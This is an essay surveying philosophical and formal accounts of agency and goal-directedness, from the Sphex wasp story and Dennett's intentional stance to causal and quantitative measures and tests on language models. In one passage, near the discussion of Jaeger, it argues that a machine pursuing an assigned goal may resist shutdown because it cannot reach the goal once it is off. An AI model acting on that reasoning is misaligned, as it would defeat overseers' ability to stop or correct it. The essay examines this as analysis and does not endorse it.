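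In the popular story, a wasp will go on inspecting her burrow forever if an experimenter keeps moving her prey. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how this version spread, although Fabre's own results had been mixed. H. G. Wells and two co-authors told the story in a 1931 biology book, and added in the same paragraph that when George and Elizabeth Peckham tried the experiment in America, their wasp eventually dragged her prey straight in. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who had read that book, retold the story in 1963 but left out the Peckhams. By the time Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge, the story was about all such wasps. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routine that looks intelligent.

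The experiments that Keijzer found don't support the claim that a wasp will repeat its nest visit endlessly if its prey keeps being moved. The Peckhams' wasp gave up the routine after four to seven rounds. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends saw wasps of another species repeat it up to twenty times before they stopped. Walter Teschner saw only three or four repetitions in a related species in 1959, and noticed that some of these wasps went inside to turn round, so the trip wasn't a pointless check. Jane Brockmann ran the most careful test, published in 1985, on 31 wasps. Twelve repeated the visit through all fifteen displacements, ten stopped repeating it, five stopped looking for the prey and four didn't finish for other reasons. She thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey can jam in the nest when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

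Baerends also found that a wasp looks after several nests at once, and that a single inspection of one affects how much food she brings to it for the rest of that day and even the next. These findings weaken the case for treating the wasp's behavior as a chain of triggered routines, which rested largely on one dramatic example of repeated behavior, though they don't show that wasps have beliefs.

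The story may have lasted partly because it suited people who agreed on little else. Fabre believed that God had fixed each species' instincts, while Wooldridge wanted to show that brains are machinery. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* relays the historian Jessica Riskin's account of a long conflict between those who credited the activity of living things to a divine engineer and those who credited it to mechanical parts, though neither view treats the organism itself as the one acting.

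### Why no present machine would qualify

If agency requires self-maintenance, artificial systems are in trouble. The argument runs:

1. An agent acts according to norms of its own, and not merely norms that a designer or observer applies to it.
2. A system has norms of its own only if it has to keep regulating its dealings with the environment in order to continue as the system it is.
3. No present artificial system keeps itself going in this way.
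4. So no present artificial system is an agent.

The conclusion covers only present systems because Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The processes that sustain one another in an agent could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices. A habit, for example, can persist because acting on it strengthens it. Barandiaran and colleagues don't discuss companies, but a company whose sales pay the staff who make the sales seems closer to being an agent than a chess program does.

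Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the conditions to language models. A model fails the individuality condition because its own activity doesn't produce it or directly affect it. It fails normativity because it doesn't generate its own goals. It partly fails asymmetry because prompts start and redirect its activity. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to leave himself notes. They also review software that adds memory, planning, self-evaluation and tools, but they still conclude that language models aren't agents. They call the model a "library-that-talks". They grant that philosophers who define the mind as information processing can comfortably count language models as agents. Their own conclusion doesn't depend on how well the models perform, so improvements since 2024 don't affect it.

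Running the model in a loop with tools helps mainly with asymmetry, because its outputs then affect its later inputs. Satisfying individuality would take something more. Suppose a language model agent sold its work to pay for its computing, and stopped when the money ran out. It would need the income to keep running, and could earn it only while running, which begins to look like processes that sustain each other. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that the model's files would survive on a disk, whereas a starved cell decays. But it is no longer obvious that the system fails, even though nothing in it is alive.

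Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that organisms can set their own goals, the first of which is to stay alive, because they manufacture themselves. In his view, an algorithm always acts on behalf of some person or organisation that supplied its objectives, its data and the computer it runs on. Computers also keep software and hardware as separate as possible, a division that organisms don't have. He concludes that no purely algorithmic system could be an agent, even inside a robot, and that if anyone ever builds a general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

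Jaeger is right that designers supply an algorithm's objectives, but evolution supplied the goals of O'Brien's cat. Barandiaran and colleagues even allow norms that come from other people, provided the individual adopts them and is affected in some way by their success or failure. Jaeger also ties agency to ability, and claims that algorithms can't handle common sense or ambiguous situations. Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree with him that language models aren't agents, report that these models have passed common-sense reasoning tests designed to be hard for them. Even if this is mimicry, as Jaeger could argue, it shows that mimicry can achieve much of what he thought it couldn't.

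A critic may object that if "agent" means something that maintains itself, software is excluded by definition. The critic has a point about the premise that an agent's norms must be its own. One of the definitions that Barandiaran and colleagues started from, by the roboticist Randall Beer, lets an agent pursue "internal or external goals". Their examples don't require the premise either, since we can exclude the tremor for having no goal without asking where goals come from. They do have a reason for adding the premise, because without it an observer has to decide what a system's goal is, whereas a cell that fails to feed itself will die however anyone describes it. But they present their definition as one of minimal agency and don't expect it to fit every legitimate use of the word.

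A machine given a goal by somebody else may resist shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. This could happen even if Jaeger is right that machines have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves. His conclusion is therefore not a reason to be reassured, or to concentrate public debate on today's narrow tools instead of the prospect of artificial agents, as he recommends.

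## Agency as a useful way of describing a system

Barandiaran and colleagues looked for norms that belong to the system itself, so that no observer would have to decide what its goal is. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) took a rival approach that starts with the observer. He asked what people gain by treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires, and his main example was a chess-playing computer.

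### Three ways to predict a chess program

Suppose you are playing against the program and want to know its next move. Dennett describes three strategies, which he calls stances.

From the *physical stance*, you predict the computer's move by finding out the state of every circuit and using the laws of physics to trace the electrical energy through the machine. This would work in principle, but the calculation is far too long to carry out. The physical stance is more useful for predicting breakdowns, and it is the only stance that can. For example, you can use it to predict that the computer won't reply if it isn't plugged in.

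From the *design stance*, you ignore the circuits, assume the machine will run its program correctly, and work through the program's instructions by hand.

From the *intentional stance*, you ignore the program as well. You assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and you predict that it will play the best move given that goal and information. If you have left your queen undefended, you expect to lose it.

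Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the code. An opponent's best hope was to treat the program like an intelligent human player. If she refused, he added, she would have to "accept its checkmates". He also admitted that the method works less well when the machine is better than the predictor at finding good moves, as is now normal. A human player often can't predict a modern program's next move, but she can be very confident that she will lose, which she would struggle to learn from the circuits or the code.

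In 1971 Dennett claimed only that people can predict the computer by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) calls this strategy the intentional stance, and holds that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Dennett considered the objection that the strategy also works on a lectern. If we say the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He replied that we could already predict this without the intentional stance. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

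Applied to agency, this reply suggests that a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour and simpler descriptions do not. A description is simpler if it takes less information and calculation to use.

Describing a rock rolling down a hill as an agent is not very useful. If we said that it wants to reach the bottom, we would still need physics to explain why it comes to rest in a hollow halfway down. The same physics predicts the rest of its path, so attributing a desire to it adds nothing.

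The thermostat is harder to classify, and Dennett counts it as having beliefs only as an extremely degenerate case. Its "beliefs" are hardly about temperature, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He imagines giving it the ability to see when people are shivering, some knowledge of geography (so that it expects cold in Winnipeg in December) and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs, and it becomes harder to interpret its internal states as being about anything except heating the room.

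In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a stricter test, a "unity condition". Describing a system by its goals must capture something its behaviors have in common that describing its mechanisms would miss. An animal may seek food in many different ways, set off by different sensory inputs. Physiology is unlikely to show what these have in common, but saying that the animal is after food does. An ordinary thermostat seems to fail this test, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

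### Whether the answer depends on who is predicting

Robert Nozick objected that on Dennett's view, whether people have beliefs would depend on who is observing them. He imagined Martians so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. These Martians can predict every human movement from physics without needing to mention beliefs.

Dennett answered that these Martians would be missing something real. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they could correctly predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords and still not see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. This pattern exists whether or not they notice it. He concluded that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective".

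Dennett's answer seems right about the pattern, but it deals with only half of the criterion. The intentional stance predicts the stockbroker equally well whoever is watching, but whether an easier method also predicts him depends on the observer, since the Martians can do the physics with almost no effort. Dennett could drop the comparison of effort and rely on the pattern alone, but he would then need another way to exclude the lectern. Bennett's condition could provide one, because the lectern does only one thing and so has nothing to unify.

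*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes a different objection, that predicting behaviour is not the same as finding its causes. It prefers theories that explain how an act begins. Davidson's nervous climber shows why this difference matters, because the intentional stance correctly predicts that he will let go, but he does so unintentionally. A defender of Dennett can reply that one correct prediction was never enough, and that the stance would predict the climber's behaviour wrongly if the rope were sticky.

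### Any behaviour fits some goal

The same difficulty arises with objects other than the lectern. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) mentions a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C and so can have the goal of doing that.

The same difficulty appears in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour. A researcher watches a robot and looks for a reward function that would make its behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything always works, because every possible behaviour then earns the same total.

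The researcher might rule out the zero reward by requiring that the observed behaviour be the *only* optimal one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows that this doesn't help, even if the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. If those responses involve no randomness, some combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment always makes them the only optimal ones. For example, the system can be said to "believe" that any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. The full proof is in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

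McGregor and colleagues prove that if a set of beliefs fits a system now, an updated version will fit after the system's next observation, so silly beliefs can keep making sense as new information arrives. (The updated version has to assume that the system hasn't yet reached its goal. A system that only needs to succeed once can ignore the possibility that it already has, because nothing it does would matter then.) This result can fail for systems with limited memory, and the researchers suspect that such limits might help separate sensible attributions from silly ones.

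So an observer needs some principle besides fit with the behaviour for preferring one goal to another, and the obvious candidate is simplicity. "It wants to win at chess" is much shorter than a list of every move the program would make. A belief that any departure from those moves would be fatal is no shorter than the list, because we can't state the belief without listing the moves.

Choosing the simplest description may still leave too many possibilities. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that Occam's razor is not enough to infer the preferences of irrational agents. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Both descriptions are short, and an observer has to guess the player's goal and skill together.

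### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. A "device" description gives a system's output for each input. An "agent" description gives a goal, and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best achieves it. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

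Here M_g is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, weighted by how plausible each description was beforehand. M_d is the same average for the device descriptions.

Suppose a toy car in a maze passes five junctions and turns left, left, right, left, right. This is the shortest route to one of the maze's four exits. The shortest route to any other exit matches at most two of these turns. Each of the four agent descriptions takes one exit as the car's goal and has a weight of 1/4. The two device descriptions, "always turn left" and "always turn right", each have a weight of 1/2. Under every description, the car makes the predicted turn 90% of the time.

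- The goal that fits gives the route a probability of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Multiplying by 1/4 gives M_g ≈ 0.148, and the other exits add less than 0.001.
- "Always turn left" gets three turns right and two wrong, which has a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0073. For "always turn right" the figure is 0.9² × 0.1³ ≈ 0.0008. The average is M_d ≈ 0.004.
- So P(agent) ≈ 0.148 / (0.148 + 0.004) ≈ 0.97.

If we change the device descriptions to include all 32 fixed sequences of five turns, and weight them equally, M_d rises to 1/32, or about 0.031, and the probability that the car is an agent falls to about 0.83. If we then replace the four exits with 32 trivial goals, such as turning left, left, right, left, right, M_g is also 1/32 and the probability is exactly one half. The probability changed even though the car did the same thing each time. Once we allow a goal for every possible behaviour, we can't tell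 by watching the car whether it is an agent.

Orseau and colleagues ran their test in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their own last move, while the agents headed for one of the balloons. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probability, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

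| What the system did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

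Most of these results are what we would expect. The slow trip to the blue balloon still counts as agency, because simple reactions would be unlikely to get there at all. In the switching case, the result depends on what the experimenter assumes about agents. The agent score is 30.30 if the model lets agents change their goals, but 92.14 if it doesn't, in which case the system counts as a device.

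Another weakness is that the method divides all the probability between agents and devices, so "probably a device" can just mean that the agent model was slightly worse. The method gives a 92% probability that the randomly moving system is a device, but guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6, better than either model.

The test doesn't require planning inside the system. Orseau and colleagues discuss the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is very short. They consider the thermostat a borderline case because the mechanical description, "start heating if it's too cold", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting".

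They also describe a general version that covers every device a computer could simulate and gives shorter descriptions more weight. If computing time is ignored, a device description can include a planner that turns goals into actions. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the fixed length of that planner, however complicated the agent's behaviour is. This is a mathematical version of Nozick's Martians. Penalising descriptions for computing time makes the difference larger, but it can also make everything look like an agent, because the penalty leaves out the planning in agent descriptions. They suggest counting the length of each goal twice to compensate, which is reasonable, though nothing in the system's behaviour shows that two is the right number.

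McGregor and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to this approach, since it means that both agents and non-agents can produce any deterministic behaviour. The approach can survive this because it compares how well each description does, rather than only checking whether one exists. But an observer has to supply the weights. There is also little evidence about how the method works outside toy settings. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested it only in small gridworlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

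### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that this dependence on the observer affects every part of agency. They adapt Barandiaran's conditions into four requirements and claim that an observer has to make a choice before judging each one. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

We can draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings in different places. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers. This choice can change important facts about the program, such as which policy is optimal for it.

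A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball falls because of energy from the ball. To say where an action starts, we need a model of what causes what. Kenton and colleagues have a method for finding agents in such models, but they acknowledge that it depends on which variables the model contains. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives an example of two essentially identical versions of a model in which the method finds an agent in only one.

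*The goal.* Every system fits some goal, so we need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.

Whether a program with a fixed response to each input is adaptive depends on what "adaptive" means. Its output changes when its input changes, but it always responds to the same input in the same way.

Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and they call the choices that make up a frame "arbitrary". That could mean that the system doesn't determine the choice, or that no choice is better than any other. Their argument supports the first meaning but doesn't establish the second.

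Velocity depends on the frame of reference, but it is still objective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and neither is her one true velocity. Each frame still has a correct answer, and there is a rule for converting one answer into another. Observers in both frames also agree about how fast she is moving relative to her seat. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) similarly requires any theory that doesn't fix an observer to supply rules for comparing different observers' accounts.

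Nobody has such a rule for agency. Abel and colleagues say they don't yet have a rigorous definition of a frame or a formal proof of their claim. The comparison with velocity therefore shows only that agency could be both relative and objective.

Some of the four claims are also less troubling than they sound. A person holding a stick weighs more than the person alone, but this doesn't make weight arbitrary, because we are weighing two different things. Abel and colleagues anticipate this point about boundaries and reply that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. Their argument about adaptation seems to depend on two meanings of one word, and choosing one removes the ambiguity. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) in effect uses the stricter meaning. It requires a system to transform the information it receives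 irreversibly, and to be able to change how it does so over time. An ordinary thermostat can't change how it processes information.

The claims are also about "nearly all" or "many" cases, and the one about the source of action is only that frames disagree in some cases. These claims could all be true even if some systems are agents in every frame that anyone has a good reason to use. A woman who shuts a window because she is cold is a plausible example.

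### Which frames might be better than others

The claim about goals is the most serious, because trivial goals are always available. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest developing Dennett's idea that we should prefer those that predict or explain well. This gives us a reason to reject trivial goals. Suppose we put the toy car at a new starting point. If its goal is to reach the exit, we can work out its new route before it moves, but if its goal is to turn left, left, right, left, right, we expect the same turns as before. An observer who sees the car take a new route to the exit can always invent another trivial goal that fits, but only afterwards. McGregor's theorem doesn't remove this difference, because constructing the trivial attribution requires knowing the behaviour first.

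Another possibility is to look inside the system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs and a goal, instead of comparing how well different stances predict it. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters.) The system's internal states have to work as beliefs about what it can't see, and its actions have to be optimal given those beliefs. This rules out some interpretations that fit the behaviour alone, but more than one may remain. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) treats the behaviour of the system and its environment as physical and testable, but the goal as supplied by the observer. Another observer could attribute different goals and beliefs to the same system.

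*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) goes furthest towards giving frames a formal role. It defines an agent relative to a choice of variables, time scales and a policy for maintaining the system. An agent must be able to stay within safe conditions, remain stable enough to count as an object, and affect what lies outside it. The paper denies that this relativity involves "an arbitrary observer effect", because the choices specify which level of description is in question. Comparisons between systems are valid only if they use the same choices. This rule is sensible and would improve many informal arguments about agency, but it gives no guidance on which level to choose.

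We may not always need to choose between descriptions of a system. *a phylogeny of agents*, a forum post responding to Abel and colleagues, asks what kind of agent an ant colony is, since different disciplines describe it differently. If one description predicts how the colony divides its labour and another predicts how it solves problems, both can be correct.

The rule about matching choices is useful for the language model examples. One person may draw the boundary around the model alone, so that the software calling it and the file holding its plan are part of the environment. Another may draw it around all three and find that "it is trying to fix the bug" predicts the next forty steps better than any description of the model's parameters. Where they draw the boundary also affects how many agents they count in a group of copies. If they still disagree after drawing the same boundary, they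 probably disagree about what counts as a goal. They can test part of this disagreement by giving the system a new obstacle and comparing their predictions.

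## Goal-directedness defined and measured by intervention

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition of agency on experiments such as putting a new obstacle in a system's way. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions affected the world in a different way.

For example, a firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably change the price. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it blocks the pipe only by accident.

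Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. The comparison also works badly for a single choice between two options, because "it went left" is already as short as any description of a goal.

### The mouse on the ice

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a node and an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Researchers find out where the arrows go by setting a variable from outside, which is called intervening, and seeing what else changes. Moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so no arrow runs from the needle to the weather.

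Kenton and colleagues use a mouse as their example. It stands on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. The graph has three nodes in a row:

choice → position → cheese obtained

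This graph would look the same if the mouse chose by tossing a coin, so it can't show whether the mouse is after the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a *mechanism node* for each variable to represent how that variable is produced. The mouse's policy is the mechanism for its choice, and the slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism for its position. The mechanism for the last node includes where the cheese tends to be.

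The experimenter now changes one of the mechanisms and sees whether the mouse's policy changes too. At the start, going right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with a probability of 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these numbers swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start going left. If the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, the numbers also swap, and the mouse should aim left to end up on the right.

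If the policy changes in these ways, the experimenter draws arrows to it from the other two mechanism nodes. These arrows run against the direction of the original graph because the consequences of the choice now help explain the choice. In a forum post on the same framework, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues say that when one mechanism adapts to changes in another, the one that adapts may belong to a decision and the other to whatever the decision is meant to optimise. This is certain to hold only if the agents are ideal players as game theory describes them.

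The mouse also has to be able to find out about the change. If somebody moves the cheese once, without the mouse seeing, even a perfectly rational mouse will go right. Kenton and colleagues imagine many trials, with a change that lasts through all of them so that the mouse can learn about it. MacDermott and colleagues' post uses the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because it makes the grass greener. He would water less if he knew that he had a kind of grass that needed less water.

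Dickinson's experiment with rats was a test of this sort. The heavily trained rats that kept pressing the lever for worthless food were not acting as agents under Kenton and colleagues' definition, at least while he watched them.

### Whose adaptation the test detects

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have adapted. If they had known about the altered heater, they would have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was hot. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

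A program that has finished reinforcement learning is usually not an agent by the same definition. Its parameters no longer change, so if someone swaps the controls for left and right, it will keep pressing the ones that used to work. Training it again would teach it the new controls, so the training process does count as an agent.

The same reasoning applies to *E. coli* as to the thermostat. If anticlockwise rotation of its motors made the cell tumble, its present wiring would make it tumble more often as it approached sugar. Natural selection would have wired such a bacterium differently, but a single cell can't rewire itself. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, counted a bacterium as an agent.

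Language models are harder to classify. If a user tells a capable model in the prompt that the command "delete" now saves a file, the model will probably start using "delete" to save files, although its parameters haven't changed. One could describe this as the same policy receiving a different input, or as the model learning how its actions affect the world and adapting. MacDermott and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They use Dennett's ranking of creatures by how they adapt, which runs from evolution through experience and planning to learning from others. They put language models on the highest level because people can teach them things in a prompt.

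On that reading, running a language model in a loop with tools matters, because the model could then run "delete", see that the file is still there, and work out what happened. Without the loop, the same model answering a single question can learn of the new command only if somebody mentions it. The standard theory of action gave no such reason to treat the two cases differently.

Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient. They regard it as an important insight because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them. Calling a system goal-directed can therefore be a claim about the people or the training behind it. Someone who wants to know whether a program will find a way round an obstacle tomorrow needs to apply the test to the program alone.

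The definition has two other limitations. It depends on which variables a researcher labels as mechanisms. It also gives only a yes or a no, so it can't represent one mouse as keener on cheese than another.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which shares two authors with Kenton and colleagues' paper, gives a number instead of a yes or no. Following Dennett, it judges a goal by how well the goal predicts what a system does. The score is how much better the goal predicts this than uniform guessing, which gives every option the same probability.

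A goal doesn't predict anything until we say how good the system is at pursuing it. The paper therefore considers every level of success that is possible. For each level, it takes the policy that reaches that level while being as random as possible in every other respect. This is called the maximum-entropy policy, entropy being a measure of randomness, and it avoids building in assumptions about the system beyond its goal and its success. For a single choice, it gives each option d a probability of

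π_β(d) = exp(β · u(d)) / Σ exp(β · u(d′))

where u(d) is the expected utility of the option and the sum runs over all the options. The number β stands for how reliably the system picks better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option almost every time. With n options, the score is

score = max over β of E[ln π_β(d) − ln(1/n)]

where E is the average over what the system actually does. For a series of decisions, the terms for each decision are added together before averaging. The unit is the nat, which is what comes from using natural logarithms.

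In a simple example, a mouse can go towards the cheese or away from it, and its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

- If it goes to the cheese 50% of the time, the best prediction is β = 0. This is the same as uniform guessing, so the score is 0.
- If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is β = ln 2, which gives the two options weights of 2 and 1/2 and so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. For guessing it is ln(1/2) ≈ −0.69. The score is the difference, about 0.19.
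- If it always goes to the cheese, the prediction improves as β grows without limit. The log probability approaches 0, so the score is about 0.69, the highest possible with two options.

These scores measure evidence. One choice by the 80% mouse provides little, but 20 independent choices provide about 3.9 nats, which means the goal typically makes the record about 47 times as probable as guessing does. Larger problems give a system more chances to provide evidence, so a score from a large maze isn't comparable with one from a single choice.

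A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, with a negative β. The paper accepts this because the score is meant to measure how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. Anyone who prefers to call this mouse negatively goal-directed can put a minus sign in front of the score.

#### When nobody knows the goal

Researchers often don't know a system's goal, but they can calculate the score for many possible goals and keep the highest score. For the mouse, only three goals need checking, because it can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or be indifferent. For larger problems, the paper's method is to represent the goal with a neural network and adjust the network until it predicts the behaviour as well as possible.

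One experiment used a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the program towards it. The goal region varied from one to four squares long, and the program always followed the best policy for reaching it.

| Length of the goal region | Score for the real goal | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
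| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The real goal scored much lower for the larger regions, because more policies succeed at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The best goal the search found still scored high, because the program always headed for the nearest part of the region, and "reach these few squares" predicted its route better than "reach any of the goal squares". The search can therefore attribute to a system a narrower goal than the one it was built to pursue. In the first row, the goal it found scored lower than the real one, so the search isn't certain to find the best candidate.

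The search also can't include every goal. If utility may depend on the system's own actions, any system that never acts randomly gets the highest possible score, as with the toy car's trivial goals, so the paper considers it uninformative to score a language model against the text it produces. Researchers have to choose other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. If they leave out the one the system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low, and the paper warns that failing to find a goal is not evidence that the system has none.

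A theorem in the paper makes the choice a little easier. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through certain intermediate states, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for those states as for the outcome. Researchers who suspect that a system is pursuing a distant outcome can therefore look for signs of this in how it affects the intermediate states.

A high score can also mislead. A mouse that always runs to the right will seem to want cheese as long as the cheese is on the right. The score describes behaviour only in the conditions where researchers observed it. The paper suggests that changing those conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour, but it leaves combining the two methods to future work.

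#### Mazes without cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) tests the definition on awkward cases. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good, so the definition can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. It also can't detect a goal in a stone, which can't move, or in a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes.

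The formula seems to handle all of these. If nothing the mouse does affects the outcome, the maximum-entropy policy is uniform guessing and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. This is a minor problem if the score measures evidence, because a maze with no cheese gives no evidence about whether a mouse likes cheese.

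Their point about how finely to describe goals is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and it may want it now or later. An experimenter could tell some of these goals apart by swapping the cheese for something else, but there is always a more detailed goal to test. A second mouse creates another problem. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what each expects of the other. Rajcic and Søgaard report that the computation needed to solve such cases grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

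They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* already concedes much of this, since its scores depend on the chosen variables. But there is still a fact about how well a given model fits a given system, much as there is a fact about how fast a passenger is moving relative to the train. So the objection limits what a score can mean, but it doesn't make the score arbitrary.

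Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, think that goal-directedness and autonomy don't give us everything we want from a concept of agency. Their alternative measure is *empowerment*, the most information that a system's choice of action could carry about what it expects to observe next. If three actions are certain to lead to three different observations, empowerment is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. If they all lead to the same observation, it is zero. Wilson and colleagues use it to distinguish programs with zero, intermediate and high agency in a T-shaped maze. But empowerment is a better measure of influence than of having a goal. It depends on what a system could bring about, so a program that wanders at random could have as much of it as one that heads straight for the cheese.

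### Failing and not trying

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time may be clumsy, or it may not care very much. Its score of 0.19 is the same in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

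goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model is stacking blocks, and random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average. If the model's abilities would allow 17 cm and it averages 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A much less able model whose abilities would allow only 16 cm scores 1 if it averages 16 cm.

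It is difficult to find out what a model could do if it tried, so Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and test the model on each part separately. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The average result of 10,000 simulations is their estimate of what the model could have achieved.

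In the first of three other tasks, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The third was the same as the second but with the noisy measurements. None of the tasks used more than five blocks.

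In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested three Google Gemini models, three OpenAI GPT models and two Anthropic Claude models. They ran each task 30 times with each number of blocks. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. These two seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the results were too uncertain to confirm this.

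The models held back most obviously when measuring. Each took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but built a poor tower instead.

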